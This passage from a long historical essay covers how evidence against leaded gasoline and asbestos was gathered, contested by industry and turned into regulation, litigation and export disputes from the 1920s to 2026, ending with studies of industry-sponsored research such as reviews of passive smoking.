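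A gap of 4.5 IQ points matters across a whole population. IQ tests are designed so that about 2.3% of people score below 70. If everyone lost 4.5 points, that share would rise to about 4.5%. Kehoe's definition of poisoning would not have counted any of these losses.

### The national blood survey of 1976–1980

A US government survey linked lead in gasoline to lead in blood, although that was not its purpose. From 1976 to 1980, the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey sent mobile clinics to 64 areas and measured the lead in the blood of nearly 10,000 people. Over the four years, the average blood lead level fell 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, while the amount of lead used in gasoline fell by about half. Joseph Annest and his colleagues published the comparison in 1983.

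This was stronger evidence than most pairs of falling trends, for several reasons. Blood lead followed the shorter ups and downs in gasoline lead as well as the overall decline. It also fell in every group the researchers examined: children and adults, black and white people, and city and rural residents. Old paint mainly poisons small children in run-down housing, so cleaning it up could not have lowered blood lead in all these groups. Much of the fall in gasoline lead was also unrelated to concern about health. New cars had catalytic converters, which clean exhaust but are destroyed by lead, so their owners had to buy unleaded fuel.

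The lead companies reasonably objected that the survey was not designed to measure trends, because its clinics visited different places at different times. Annest's team adjusted for region, season, income and other differences, and statisticians who reviewed the dispute for EPA agreed that the fall was real. Manufacturers were also reducing the lead in food cans then, which probably accounts for some of the fall. But the result contradicted the industry's argument that lead in the blood was mostly natural, because in that case taking lead out of gasoline should have made little difference.

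### Counting deaths among asbestos workers

Asbestos researchers needed a complete list of workers and records of deaths over many years, but no new equipment. They used the general population's death rates for men of the same ages over the same years to calculate how many deaths to expect.

Richard Doll, who had helped link smoking to lung cancer, studied lung cancer among workers at Turner Brothers Asbestos in Rochdale after the company asked him to in 1953. Among 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in the dusty parts of the factory, he found 11 deaths from lung cancer, when 0.8 would have been normal. The study was small, but if the men's true risk had been normal, the chance of 11 or more deaths would have been about one in a billion.

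The company tried to stop the paper, but Doll published it in 1955. Tweedale (2007), in *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology*, credits him with fortitude but notes that he revised his drafts to suggest that the dust rules of 1931 had eliminated the danger. Some historians think he did this under company pressure. The data could not show whether the rules had worked, because few men hired after 1931 had worked there long enough.

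J. C. Wagner had no list of the people exposed to asbestos when he reported the 33 South African mesothelioma cases in 1960, so he could not calculate how many cases to expect or what share of exposed people would fall ill. But the tumour was so rare that chance could hardly explain so many cases linked to the same asbestos fields.

In 1951 a lawyer asked Irving Selikoff, a chest doctor in New Jersey, to examine 17 workers from a local asbestos insulation factory. In 1962 Selikoff asked the insulation workers' union for help with a proper study. The union's records listed men whom no single employer could have traced, who insulated pipes and boilers in buildings with asbestos. In 1964 he and his colleagues reported on 632 of these men, who had all joined the union before 1943. He then followed almost everyone in the trade in the United States and Canada from 1967 to 1976.

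| Study | People | Lung cancer deaths | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doll, 1955 | 113 factory workers | 11 | 0.8 | 14 |
| Selikoff, 1964 | 632 insulators | 45 (including cancers of the lung's lining) | 6.6 | 7 |
| Selikoff, 1979 | 17,800 insulators | 486 | 106 | 5 |

The larger study also recorded 175 deaths from mesothelioma, when almost none would normally be expected. The men in the study had worked with the finished product, often only part of the time, so rules written for factories did not cover them. The companies could no longer present asbestos disease as a problem of old, badly ventilated mills.

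### The criticisms of Selikoff

Most of Selikoff's critics have been connected with the defence of asbestos lawsuits. Schachtman Law's *Selikoff Timeline & Asbestos Litigation History (Revised)*, a lawyer's hostile but detailed blog post, collects their main complaints. Some are about his unusual medical education, which has no bearing on how many insulators died, but others deserve an answer.

One criticism is that the union helped fund the research and the 1964 paper did not say so. Selikoff also testified for workers seeking compensation. The criticism is fair, because the union had a financial interest in the result, just as the companies did in theirs, and readers should have known. The best reason to trust the main finding anyway is that Doll had found an even higher risk in a company's own records.

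The blog also points out that union members had heard about the cancer theory before Selikoff asked them about smoking, so they had a motive to understate how much they smoked. But smoking could not explain the excess lung cancer. If half of all men smoke and smokers get lung cancer ten times as often as non-smokers, a trade in which every man smoked would have less than twice the average rate. Selikoff's first group had seven times the average rate. Smoking did make asbestos far more dangerous, as Selikoff told the union in 1967, when he said he had yet to see a lung cancer in an asbestos worker who didn't smoke.

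In a 1972 comparison, Selikoff saw more signs of asbestos disease on X-rays than the other experts did. This casts doubt on his estimates of how many living workers had scarred lungs, but not on his counts of deaths. His larger study has a subtler bias, because he used medical records to correct the causes of death for insulators but took the expected numbers from uncorrected death certificates. Using certificates for both lowers the lung cancer deaths from 486 to 429, which is still four times the expected number.

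The critics have a stronger case where Selikoff went beyond his data. In 1968 he told Congress that all types of asbestos were equally potent, but his studies could not show this because the insulators had used a mixture of types. He also testified in court that asbestos caused stomach and bowel cancers. His first group had 29 deaths from these cancers, when he expected about nine, but forty years later the US Institute of Medicine judged the evidence "suggestive but not sufficient".

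### Retaliation against Patterson and Needleman

According to Needleman, Patterson wrote to him in 1992 that representatives of the Ethyl Corporation had visited after his 1965 paper and tried to buy him with research money. Patterson lectured them on how future scientists would show that they were poisoning people. Afterwards, he lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and a large one with the American Petroleum Institute, and some of Caltech's trustees tried to get him fired. In a 1995 Caltech oral history, Patterson added that the oil companies had tried to get the Atomic Energy Commission to cut him off.

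These are Patterson's memories from about 30 years later, and Tilton's memoir doesn't mention the lost contracts. The loss of the oil money is easy to believe and not very sinister by itself, since companies rarely pay for research that damages them. Pressing his employer and a government agency would be much worse, but Patterson's word is the only evidence for it.

Patterson's exclusion from official advice is better documented. In 1970 the EPA paid the National Research Council to review lead in the air. The council left out Patterson and two other scientists who had raised concerns about lead, and a staff member said the other two might disrupt the committee's work. The council then asked a DuPont scientist to write the sections on adult health and on compounds such as tetraethyl lead. The report found no conclusive evidence that lead in air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre raised blood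 lead, and the industry presented this as a clean bill of health. In 1978 the council appointed Patterson to a new panel, where he wrote a 78-page dissent because he thought his colleagues were still too cautious.

In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry formally accused Needleman of manipulating his data, Kovarik writes. The scientific complaints were that Needleman had excluded too many children and handled the other variables badly. An EPA panel took them seriously and concluded in 1983 that his study neither proved nor disproved an effect. Needleman reanalysed the data and found the same effect, and EPA's scientific advisers then accepted the work.

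In 1991 critics took a misconduct complaint against Needleman to the National Institutes of Health. Kovarik traces the idea for the complaint to a law firm that represented Ethyl. A University of Pittsburgh hearing board and later a federal office found no misconduct. Kovarik calls this a vindication, which is right about the fraud charge but a little too generous about the paper, because the investigators criticised its description of how the children were selected. Needleman published a correction in 1994. By then, researchers in several countries had found similar effects in other children. Needleman worried that junior scientists who saw what had happened to him would choose safer subjects.

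### Who paid and who held the records

None of these scientists depended entirely on the company whose product was in question, though they were less independent than their admirers suggest. Oil companies paid for much of Patterson's early work because a colleague had persuaded them that lead isotopes could help locate oil. Patterson could continue because the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health also gave him grants, and the US military flew his equipment to the poles. Kehoe's laboratory had no rival with such funding in the 1930s, when there was little public money for this research.

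Access to evidence mattered at least as much as money. Scientists could test snow and children's teeth for lead without Ethyl's permission, and Selikoff had the union's records. Doll relied on Turner Brothers for his evidence, which shaped what he could do after 1955. He updated the Rochdale study in 1965 and wrote that the hazard might have been "completely eliminated", although he also called for more observations. Only 198 of the men had 20 years' experience by 1961. In 1971 one of the company's own doctors told Selikoff about several mesotheliomas at Rochdale that the published studies had left out.

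In the 1970s Doll and a younger colleague, Julian Peto, found that men who started after the rules came in were also dying of lung cancer at a higher rate. By then the company had made them agree not to publish without its approval. When Peto presented early results in America in 1976 and a newspaper reported them, the company threatened to end the study, and Doll apologised. Peto's paper appeared in the *Lancet* in 1978, after managers spent months asking for changes. He accepted some but refused to delete a passage on how white asbestos could reach the lining of the lung. In private he called the British dust limit "wildly wrong", and he later regretted saying so in print "far too obliquely".

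## Regulation, lawsuits and sales abroad, 1970–2026

Americans began to give up leaded gasoline because lead ruined catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to control other pollutants. The best evidence that leaded gasoline harmed children came later. Herbert Needleman published his study of children's teeth in 1979, and the comparison of lead in gasoline with lead in blood appeared in 1983. By then, the amount of lead in American gasoline had been falling for years.

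The Clean Air Act of December 1970 required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. General Motors chose the catalytic converter as the best way to do this. The converter is a canister in the exhaust system whose platinum surface turns these pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead coats the platinum and stops it from working, so a car with a converter always needs unleaded fuel.

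General Motors no longer had a reason to defend lead, because it and Standard Oil had sold the Ethyl Corporation to a small Virginia paper company in 1962. Kovarik points out that General Motors had been working on converters for at least four years by then, though this doesn't prove that they were the reason for the sale. In January 1970 General Motors' president, Edward Cole, publicly called for unleaded gasoline, so the largest carmaker now opposed its former partners, the additive makers.

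In January 1973 EPA issued a rule that made unleaded fuel available for the new cars. Unleaded fuel could contain at most 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, while leaded grades contained up to 4 grams. EPA only had to show that lead damaged catalytic converters, which engineers could test directly, not that it harmed children.

### EPA's three health documents

The converter rule did nothing about the lead from older cars, which would stay on the road for many years. But the Clean Air Act also let EPA restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency was new and short of staff, and it gave the job of writing a health rule to David Hanson, who was just out of graduate school, and Kenneth Bridbord, a young doctor. In their memoir, Bridbord and Hanson describe how EPA made its case three times:

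1. The first document, in February 1972, argued that city air with more than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre helped push people's blood lead above 40 micrograms per decilitre. It relied on a single equation linking lead in air to lead in blood.
2. The second, in January 1973, abandoned the equation, which independent scientists as well as the industry had criticised. It argued that gasoline added to a total burden that was already too high, especially in small children who swallowed dirt and dust from near roads.
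3. The third, in November 1973, had new studies linking lead in dirt and dust to lead in children's blood. EPA finished it quickly because the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had persuaded a court to give the agency 30 days to decide.

The industry's criticism therefore improved the rule but delayed it by almost two years. Its attacks on individual scientists had a worse effect. EPA's staff thought Clair Patterson was probably right about how much lead people carried, but they chose not to rely on his work, partly because it was hard to connect to a particular amount of lead in gasoline. The industry had also fought him so hard that a successful court challenge to his work might have overturned the whole rule.

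The companies also pressured the two officials. A lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a much better-paid job, and lawyers for the largest producer questioned Bridbord under oath for two days. One industry delegation told the head of the EPA that lead was an essential nutrient. Oil companies warned that the rule might close 50 refineries, but only one closed, a small, old refinery whose company blamed the rule.

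The Department of Health, Education and Welfare opposed the rule too, as did the departments of Transportation and Commerce. Industry lobbying was part of the reason, but some health officials also worried that a campaign against gasoline would take money and attention away from lead paint, which caused the most severe poisonings. Drivers were also queuing for fuel because of the 1973 oil embargo, and removing lead meant using more oil to get the same performance. According to Bridbord and Hanson, the rule survived mainly because John Sawhill, a senior official in the White House budget office, read the evidence and agreed with EPA.

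### *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*

The final rule required refiners to cut the average lead content of all their gasoline to 0.5 grams per gallon over five years. Ethyl, DuPont and other companies sued, and in December 1974 two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel in Washington ruled for them. According to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975), the panel found the rule "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision without a rational basis.

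EPA asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, and won by five votes to four in March 1976. The majority answered three arguments from the companies.

The companies argued first that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright replied that a hurricane can endanger a town without damaging it. He added that Congress had used different words where it wanted proof of harm, as in another section of the same law that applied only to pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health.

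Ethyl then argued that harm must at least be probable. Wright refused to require any fixed level of probability, because a small chance of a terrible harm can be as dangerous as a large chance of a lesser one. He relied on a 1975 case about a mining company that dumped asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. The judges had ordered the company to stop within a reasonable time, although no one had proved that swallowing the fibres caused cancer.

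Finally, the companies argued that EPA had to show that lead from gasoline was dangerous by itself. This requirement would have made the law nearly useless against lead. People also took in lead from food, and many poor children swallowed old paint. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell which source did the damage, so the makers of each could have blamed the others. The court allowed EPA to consider total exposure and then regulate the source that was easiest to control.

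The judges still required evidence, and after reviewing the studies they concluded that EPA had a rational basis for finding a significant risk. They also noted that EPA had ordered a gradual reduction rather than an immediate ban. But the ruling ended the principle Robert Kehoe had defended since 1925, that leaded gasoline should stay on sale until critics proved harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, and in 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let EPA act on pollution it could reasonably expect to endanger health.

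### The phase-down to 1986

Kovarik gives most of the figures for the phase-down:

| Date | Average lead per gallon (grams) | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| 1973, before the rule | 2.2 | All gasoline |
| January 1975, as planned | 1.7 | All gasoline |
| 1979, as planned (in force from October 1980) | 0.5 | All gasoline |
| November 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded gasoline only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded gasoline only |
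| January 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded gasoline only |

EPA's 1982 limit was stricter than the previous one, though it looks looser. The previous limit applied to the average lead content of all the gasoline a refiner sold, so as drivers bought more unleaded fuel, refiners could put more lead into each leaded gallon and still comply. The 1982 limit applied to the average for leaded gasoline alone.

Officials in the Reagan administration considered loosening the limits on lead in gasoline in 1981 and 1982. Bridbord and Hanson credit Joel Schwartz, an EPA analyst, with preventing this and with the calculations behind the much stricter limits of 1985 and 1986. He used the national blood survey of 1976–1980. The independent research of the late 1970s helped save the phase-down and bring lead in gasoline close to zero, though it did not start the phase-down.

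The converter created the market for unleaded fuel and divided the car and oil industries from the additive makers. The health rule faced opposition inside the government and survived in court by one vote, so EPA might well have lost if General Motors had still needed lead. But converters reduced lead use slowly, and in 1985, ten years after they arrived, 40% of the gasoline sold was still leaded. Only the health limits controlled how much lead it contained. Together, the two rules cut the lead content of American gasoline by more than 98% between 1970 and 1986. Between the mid-1970s and 1996, the average blood lead level in young children fell from 16.5 to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre, though gasoline does not account for all of the drop.

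### Workplace limits on asbestos

No large industry needed asbestos to disappear in the way that carmakers needed lead to. The first national limits came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), an agency that Congress created in 1970 to protect workers. Asbestos was the first substance for which it wrote a complete standard. The limits are in fibres per cubic centimetre of air, averaged over a working day:

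| Year | Limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 12, then 5 | OSHA adopts an existing guideline in May and cuts it by emergency order in December |
| 1972 | 5, falling to 2 in 1976 | First permanent standard |
| 1975 | 0.5 | OSHA proposes this limit but never adopts it |
| 1976 | 0.1 | The government's own workplace research institute recommends this limit |
| 1986 | 0.2 | New standards for factories and construction |
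| 1994 | 0.1 | OSHA adopts the limit recommended in 1976 |

Lemen and Landrigan attribute the failure of the 1975 proposal to industry lobbying. Four senators and two congressmen objected that companies couldn't afford the proposal, and OSHA dropped it without holding hearings. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled in a benzene case that OSHA must first show a significant risk, which in practice meant calculating the risk at both the old limit and the new one. In 1983 OSHA issued another emergency order on asbestos, but the industry challenged it and a court overturned it.

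Lemen and Landrigan call the benzene ruling unfortunate, but asking an agency to estimate what a rule will achieve seems reasonable. OSHA could do this for asbestos, and calculated that its 1986 standards would prevent 7,815 cancer deaths over 45 years. The problem was that every new limit took years of hearings and lawsuits, while workers kept breathing dust at the old limit.

Other agencies banned particular uses of asbestos. In 1973 EPA banned spraying it as insulation in buildings, and in 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned wall-patching compounds that contained it.

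### Borel and the duty to warn

American workers generally can't sue their employers over an occupational disease, because workers' compensation laws replaced such lawsuits with modest fixed payments. Lawyers for insulation workers instead sued the companies that made the insulation.

Clarence Borel installed insulation at refineries and shipyards in Texas from 1936 until 1969, when doctors found he had asbestosis. They later diagnosed mesothelioma, and he died before his case came to trial. He had known the dust was unpleasant, but he said the men believed it dissolved in the lungs. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld an award of about $79,000 to his widow, less what some manufacturers had already paid to settle.

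The companies said they could not have known that insulators were at risk until Irving Selikoff's studies of the 1960s. The court held that a manufacturer must know as much about its product as an expert does. It must follow the published research, test what it sells and warn the people who use it. None of the companies had tested the effect of their products on insulators. Under this rule a company could no longer protect itself by not looking for harm, as the makers of both lead and asbestos had done with some success.

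Gelman, a lawyer who represents injured workers, dates the modern era of asbestos litigation to *Borel*. But the jury found none of the manufacturers grossly negligent, so they faced no punitive damages. On the evidence jurors saw, the companies had been careless about a danger that others had discovered.

In 1977 lawyers for sick workers obtained the 1935 letters between Sumner Simpson of Raybestos-Manhattan and Vandiver Brown of Johns-Manville. The next year a South Carolina judge read the letters and ordered a new trial in a case that a worker's family had lost. He thought they showed a conscious effort to play down the danger for fear of lawsuits. The companies could no longer credibly say that they had learned of the hazard only in 1964, and by 1981 juries were awarding punitive damages against Johns-Manville.

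### The Manville bankruptcy

In August 1982 Johns-Manville, by then called the Manville Corporation, filed for bankruptcy, which immediately froze about 16,500 lawsuits against it. The company was profitable and its assets exceeded its existing debts. But it argued that people who had already breathed its asbestos would keep falling ill and suing into the next century, and it expected the claims to cost about $2 billion.

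Many workers saw the bankruptcy as a way to escape responsibility, and it did delay their payments for six years. But if Manville had paid each claim as it came, the money might have run out before people who fell ill later could claim. The company left bankruptcy in 1988, after setting up a trust that owned most of its shares and took over all the claims. The trust ran short of money within two years, and later paid claimants 10% of the value of their claims, then about 5%. Congress wrote the arrangement into bankruptcy law in 1994, and dozens of other asbestos companies have used it.

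Asbestos lawsuits were an expensive way to compensate people. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that about 730,000 Americans had filed claims by 2002, at a total cost of $70 billion. Claimants kept about 42% of the money, and the rest went to lawyers and other expenses. Most later claimants did not have cancer, and some had little or no disability, but they competed with dying people for the same funds.

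The lawsuits worked much better as a way to stop sales. By 2000 American asbestos consumption had fallen 98% from its 1973 peak, to 14,600 tonnes, and in 2015 the country imported only 343 tonnes. Lemen and Landrigan credit both regulation and the courts. Their effects are hard to separate, but most uses were still legal in 2000, and a manufacturer that could lawfully sell asbestos pipe still had to consider what juries might award thirty years later. The lawsuits came too late to protect the people who brought them. Borel, for example, had started work 37 years before the ruling in his case.

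Nothing similar happened with leaded gasoline. People with mesothelioma could often name the brands of insulation they had used, but no family could show that a particular company's additive had lowered a child's IQ.

### Why the 1989 asbestos ban failed

EPA began work on a general asbestos ban in 1979. After reviewing more than 100 studies, it concluded that every type of asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In July 1989 it ordered companies to stop making and importing almost all asbestos products in three stages ending in 1996. It expected the ban to cost $450 million to $800 million and to save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later. The numbers were small partly because American use had already fallen by more than 90% since 1973.

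The ban was based on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which told EPA to prevent "unreasonable" risks by the "least burdensome" means that would work. In the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down most of the ban because EPA had not met this test. Judge Jerry Smith had several objections:

- EPA had compared a total ban only with doing nothing more. It had not worked out how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save, or what they would cost.
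- It had not examined the dangers of the substitutes. An engineering study that EPA itself commissioned left open whether older cars would stop safely with asbestos-free brakes. The main alternative to asbestos water pipe was PVC, whose manufacture involves another carcinogen, vinyl chloride.
- Where it had no measurements of exposure, EPA had borrowed figures from similar jobs. It adopted this method after the hearings had closed, so nobody could challenge it. For gaskets, the borrowed figures supplied almost 80% of the expected benefit.
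- Some parts of the ban cost a great deal for each life. The ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million.

The court's points about brakes and gaskets are good. A safety agency should find out whether its rule will cause car crashes, and the companies should have had a chance to question the figures used against them. But the court overstated its point about cost. EPA's total cost divided by the total number of lives saved is between $2 million and $5.5 million per life, far less than the $43 million to $76 million for pipe. Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefit at a much lower cost per life, and Smith wrote that he would have been tempted to uphold that part of the rule if the substitutes had not been in question.

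The court also told EPA how to count deaths that occur long after exposure. Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones, and EPA had counted each life saved as a benefit in the year when the worker would have breathed the dust. Smith thought EPA should use the year when the worker would have fallen ill. Under his method, at a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing a death forty years away counts as less than a third of a life. The choice is defensible and consistent with how EPA treated costs, but it makes bans harder to justify for products that take longer to kill.

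| | Leaded gasoline, 1976 | Asbestos, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Clean Air Act | Toxic Substances Control Act |
| What EPA had to show | A significant risk of harm | An unreasonable risk that no less burdensome rule would deal with |
| How closely the court checked | Whether the decision had a rational basis | Whether substantial evidence in the record supported it |
| Comparing costs with lives | Not required | Required, including for milder alternatives |
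| What EPA had ordered | A gradual reduction | A ban in stages on nearly all products |
| Result | Upheld | Mostly struck down |

EPA had far stronger evidence of harm in the asbestos case, which it lost, than in the lead case, which it won. By 1989 researchers had counted hundreds of deaths among asbestos workers, while in 1973 nobody had yet published a convincing study of what ordinary levels of lead did to children's intelligence. The companies won the asbestos case because the law required EPA to justify its remedy as well as show the danger, not because they created doubt about the disease. Smith accepted that asbestos caused cancer and rejected their argument that EPA should have treated chrysotile differently from other types.

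Congress and EPA share the blame. Congress wrote a demanding test into the 1976 law, and EPA skipped steps that the law listed. The court invited EPA to fix its analysis and try again, but it did not. Rothschild (2024) writes that after the ruling people long regarded the law as a dead letter, although it covered thousands of chemicals besides asbestos. Only minor parts of the ban survived, which EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out* lists as flooring felt, rollboard, three kinds of paper, and any new use of asbestos. In 2016 Congress removed the words "least burdensome" from the law.

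### Selling lead additives abroad

As the American market shrank, makers of tetraethyl lead relied more on sales to countries that had not yet restricted it. The most important maker was Associated Octel, a British company with a plant at Ellesmere Port, near Liverpool. It became Octel Corporation in 1998 and Innospec in 2006.

In 1996 the World Bank recommended that every country stop using leaded gasoline and estimated that the savings in health care would be more than ten times the cost. The European Union banned most leaded gasoline in 2000, and in 2001 the World Bank and 25 African countries agreed on a plan to end its use south of the Sahara. Kovarik notes that Exxon, which as Standard Oil had co-owned Ethyl, welcomed the plan.

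Octel and then Innospec kept some of their remaining customers through bribery. In March 2010 Innospec pleaded guilty in American and British courts over payments to officials in Iraq and Indonesia. The payments in Indonesia were meant to keep the state buying the lead additive when it could have switched to unleaded fuel. In Iraq, the company also paid officials to make sure a rival additive failed a field test. NewMarket, the successor to the Ethyl Corporation, made the rival additive. It sued Innospec and settled for about $45 million.

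Innospec agreed to pay the authorities about $40 million. They would normally have demanded much more, but the company could not afford it. British courts later convicted four former executives and sent three of them to prison. Indonesia stopped selling leaded gasoline in 2006, later than its government had planned. Bribery probably explains only part of the delay, because the country's refineries also needed expensive new equipment.

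When the United Nations Environment Programme began a worldwide campaign against leaded gasoline in 2002, more than 100 countries still used it. The campaign's staff helped governments test children's blood, plan changes to refineries and reassure drivers that unleaded fuel would not damage older engines. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded gasoline, in July 2021, nearly a century after it first went on sale in Dayton.

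### Chrysotile and "safe use"

The asbestos trade also moved abroad, but with the support of national governments. Canada exported almost all of its chrysotile, mostly to poorer countries, while paying contractors to remove asbestos from its own public buildings. Its last mines stopped operating in 2011, and it banned asbestos in 2018. Brazil's Supreme Court banned asbestos in 2017, but the country kept mining it for export. Russia, Kazakhstan and China now produce most of the world's asbestos.

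Exporting countries have also blocked a fairly mild international measure, the listing of chrysotile asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention. Listing a hazardous substance does not ban it, but exporting countries must first get the importing country's informed consent. All the treaty's members must agree to a listing. The treaty's scientific experts have long recommended listing chrysotile, but a few members have refused each time. Canada led the earlier refusals, including one in 2011, and Russia and Kazakhstan have been prominent in later ones.

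The producers mainly argue that workers can use chrysotile safely if employers control the dust. Baur and Frank write in *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests* (2021) that the International Chrysotile Association, which promotes this view, gets its money from mining companies in Russia, Kazakhstan and Zimbabwe and from manufacturers in India and Mexico. Baur and Frank are not neutral either, since Frank was among the doctors who went to court to argue that the latest American ban was too weak.

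The scientific dispute is about what happens to fibres in the lungs. A British team measured asbestos in people's lung tissue and found that only 2% of the fibres were chrysotile, although chrysotile made up to 90% of the asbestos used in Britain. The team concluded that the blue and brown types cause nearly all mesotheliomas. Baur and Frank object that chrysotile breaks down in the lungs within years, by which time it may have started a cancer, so counting fibres decades later will miss it. The British team also did not measure fibres in the lining of the lungs, where mesothelioma begins and many fibres end up.

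Some reviews have estimated that the blue and brown types are a hundred to a thousand times more likely than chrysotile to cause mesothelioma. Other researchers attribute most of that gap to poor records of how much dust people breathed. Even if chrysotile is much less potent, that would not show it can be used safely, because it also causes lung cancer and asbestosis. Most of it goes into cement roofing and pipes, which builders cut with power tools on sites where no one measures dust. Britain's factory rules of 1931 did not cover such work either. A well-run factory might keep exposure very low, but the manufacturer cannot control what happens to a roofing sheet after it leaves the factory.

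Baur and Frank put world asbestos output at about 1.3 million tonnes a year. The market appears to have shrunk since then. The US Geological Survey estimates that the world used about 930,000 tonnes in 2025, about a fifth of the 1980 peak. The trade has no agreed end date.

### The position in late 2026

The American chrysotile ban of 2024 mainly affects the chlorine industry, which used asbestos filters and accounted for nearly all remaining consumption. The EPA ended imports for this use at once and gave the plants five to twelve years to convert. In June 2025, under a new administration, it told a court that it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan within weeks.

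Chemical companies asked the Fifth Circuit to remove the parts of the rule that affected them. The United Steelworkers union objected that the rule protected too few workers, because EPA had ordered interim protection for those who make titanium dioxide, a white pigment, but not for those elsewhere in the chemical industry. On 19 November 2026 the court decided that none of the challengers had standing, which left the whole rule in force. Gelman calls the rule the first asbestos ban under this law to survive an appeal, and adds that asbestos already in buildings remains unregulated.

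The ban might not have survived a ruling on its merits. On 15 September 2026 the same court struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, and the finding of risk behind it (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). EPA had written that rule under the same revised law, so removing the words "least burdensome" in 2016 has not been enough to protect such rules from being struck down.

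Leaded fuel survives mainly in small piston-engined aircraft, many of which need its high resistance to knock. It contains about 2 grams of lead per gallon, close to the average for American car fuel in 1973. In October 2023 the EPA formally concluded that these aircraft, by then the largest source of lead in the country's air, contribute to pollution that endangers public health. That finding requires the government to set limits but doesn't set any. A 2024 law requires airports that sold the fuel in 2022 to keep selling it until the end of 2030, unless they can offer an approved unleaded replacement sooner. Congress worried that pilots might use fuel that was unsafe for their engines.

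## How sponsored research shifts the evidence: studies from 1991 to 2026

The asbestos lawsuits also exposed the companies' internal papers, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand the other's. Historians later used these papers to work out how companies had managed research. In 1991, David Lilienfeld published his review of the Saranac episode, in which sponsors had a cancer finding cut from a laboratory report. Later that decade, lawsuits against cigarette makers released millions more pages. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* argues that researchers could examine how sponsored science worked only because of these releases. ToxicDocs, a free online archive, now holds more than 15 million pages on lead, asbestos, silica and vinyl chloride, according to Columbia Mailman School's *Historians Unearth a Conflict of Interest, Prompting a Retraction by The Lancet*.

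Some of these papers show plain dishonesty. Health researchers and philosophers who followed up on them also found that a body of research can mislead people even when every study in it is honest.

### The Science for Profit Model

In *The Science for Profit Model*, Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) reviewed 68 works, covering eight industries, on how companies try to influence the science that governments and doctors rely on. They coded the works line by line and sorted what they found into five broad strategies, 19 narrower ones and 64 specific tactics. They found evidence of all 19 narrower strategies in the tobacco industry, 18 in chemicals and manufacturing, and 10 in gambling.

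Lead and asbestos companies used all five broad strategies:

| Strategy | Lead | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Skew what scientists study and publish | Ethyl gets a veto over the Bureau of Mines' reports | Sponsors have the mouse tumours cut from the Saranac report |
| Influence how people interpret the evidence | Industry allies accuse Needleman of manipulating data | Chrysotile producers blame the other types of asbestos |
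| Spread favourable messages | The head of the Lead Industries Association tells a 1960s subcommittee that lead is no public health hazard | The International Chrysotile Association promotes "safe use" |
| Shape how officials use evidence | Two of the association's employees sit on a national standards committee for toxic dusts | Company representatives help choose Britain's dust limit in 1931 |
| Manufacture trust | Hayhurst writes an unsigned editorial while Ethyl pays him | A consultant to Johnson & Johnson writes an unsigned commentary on talc in 1977 |

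The subcommittee testimony and the standards committee are examples from Legg and colleagues, who add that the two employees used their committee seats to campaign for weaker limits on lead in workplace air.

The model is a good catalogue of what companies have done, but it can't show how often they do it. Legg and colleagues included only works about corporate attempts to influence science, and many of those works rely on documents from lawsuits. People rarely sue over a product that turned out to be safe, so a company that promptly published bad news about its own product would probably not appear in this literature.

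Some of the tactics are also legitimate in themselves. One is criticising the methods of an unfavourable study, and the lead companies' criticism of EPA's 1972 equation for lead in blood was correct.

A better sign of bad faith is a standard of evidence that changes with the result. Legg and colleagues quote two researchers as saying that companies ask for animal experiments when the evidence comes from people, and for human evidence when it comes from animals. The tobacco industry also campaigned for a rule that regulators should ignore any hazard that less than doubled the risk of a disease. The rule would have excluded secondhand smoke, which multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 1.2. At that ratio, about one in six lung cancers among the people exposed would not have happened without the smoke.

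### Reviews of passive smoking

*Why review articles on the health-effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995 to measure how closely their conclusions were linked to tobacco industry ties. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it. Barnes and Bero then checked whether each review's authors had taken money from the industry or joined in activities it sponsored.

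Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with industry ties had written 29 of these. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that these 29 made up 94% of all the reviews by such authors, which allows the full table to be worked out:

| Authors | "Not harmful" | Other conclusions | Share "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 29 | 2 | 94% |
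| Without known ties | 10 | 65 | 13% |

Of the 31 reviews by industry-linked authors, 29 concluded "not harmful", compared with 10 of the 75 other reviews, an odds ratio of about 94. The odds ratio was still 88.4 after Barnes and Bero adjusted for the quality of the review, peer review, topic and year, and none of those factors predicted the conclusion. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 477, because only two reviews by industry-linked authors reached another conclusion, but even 16 would be a very large effect.

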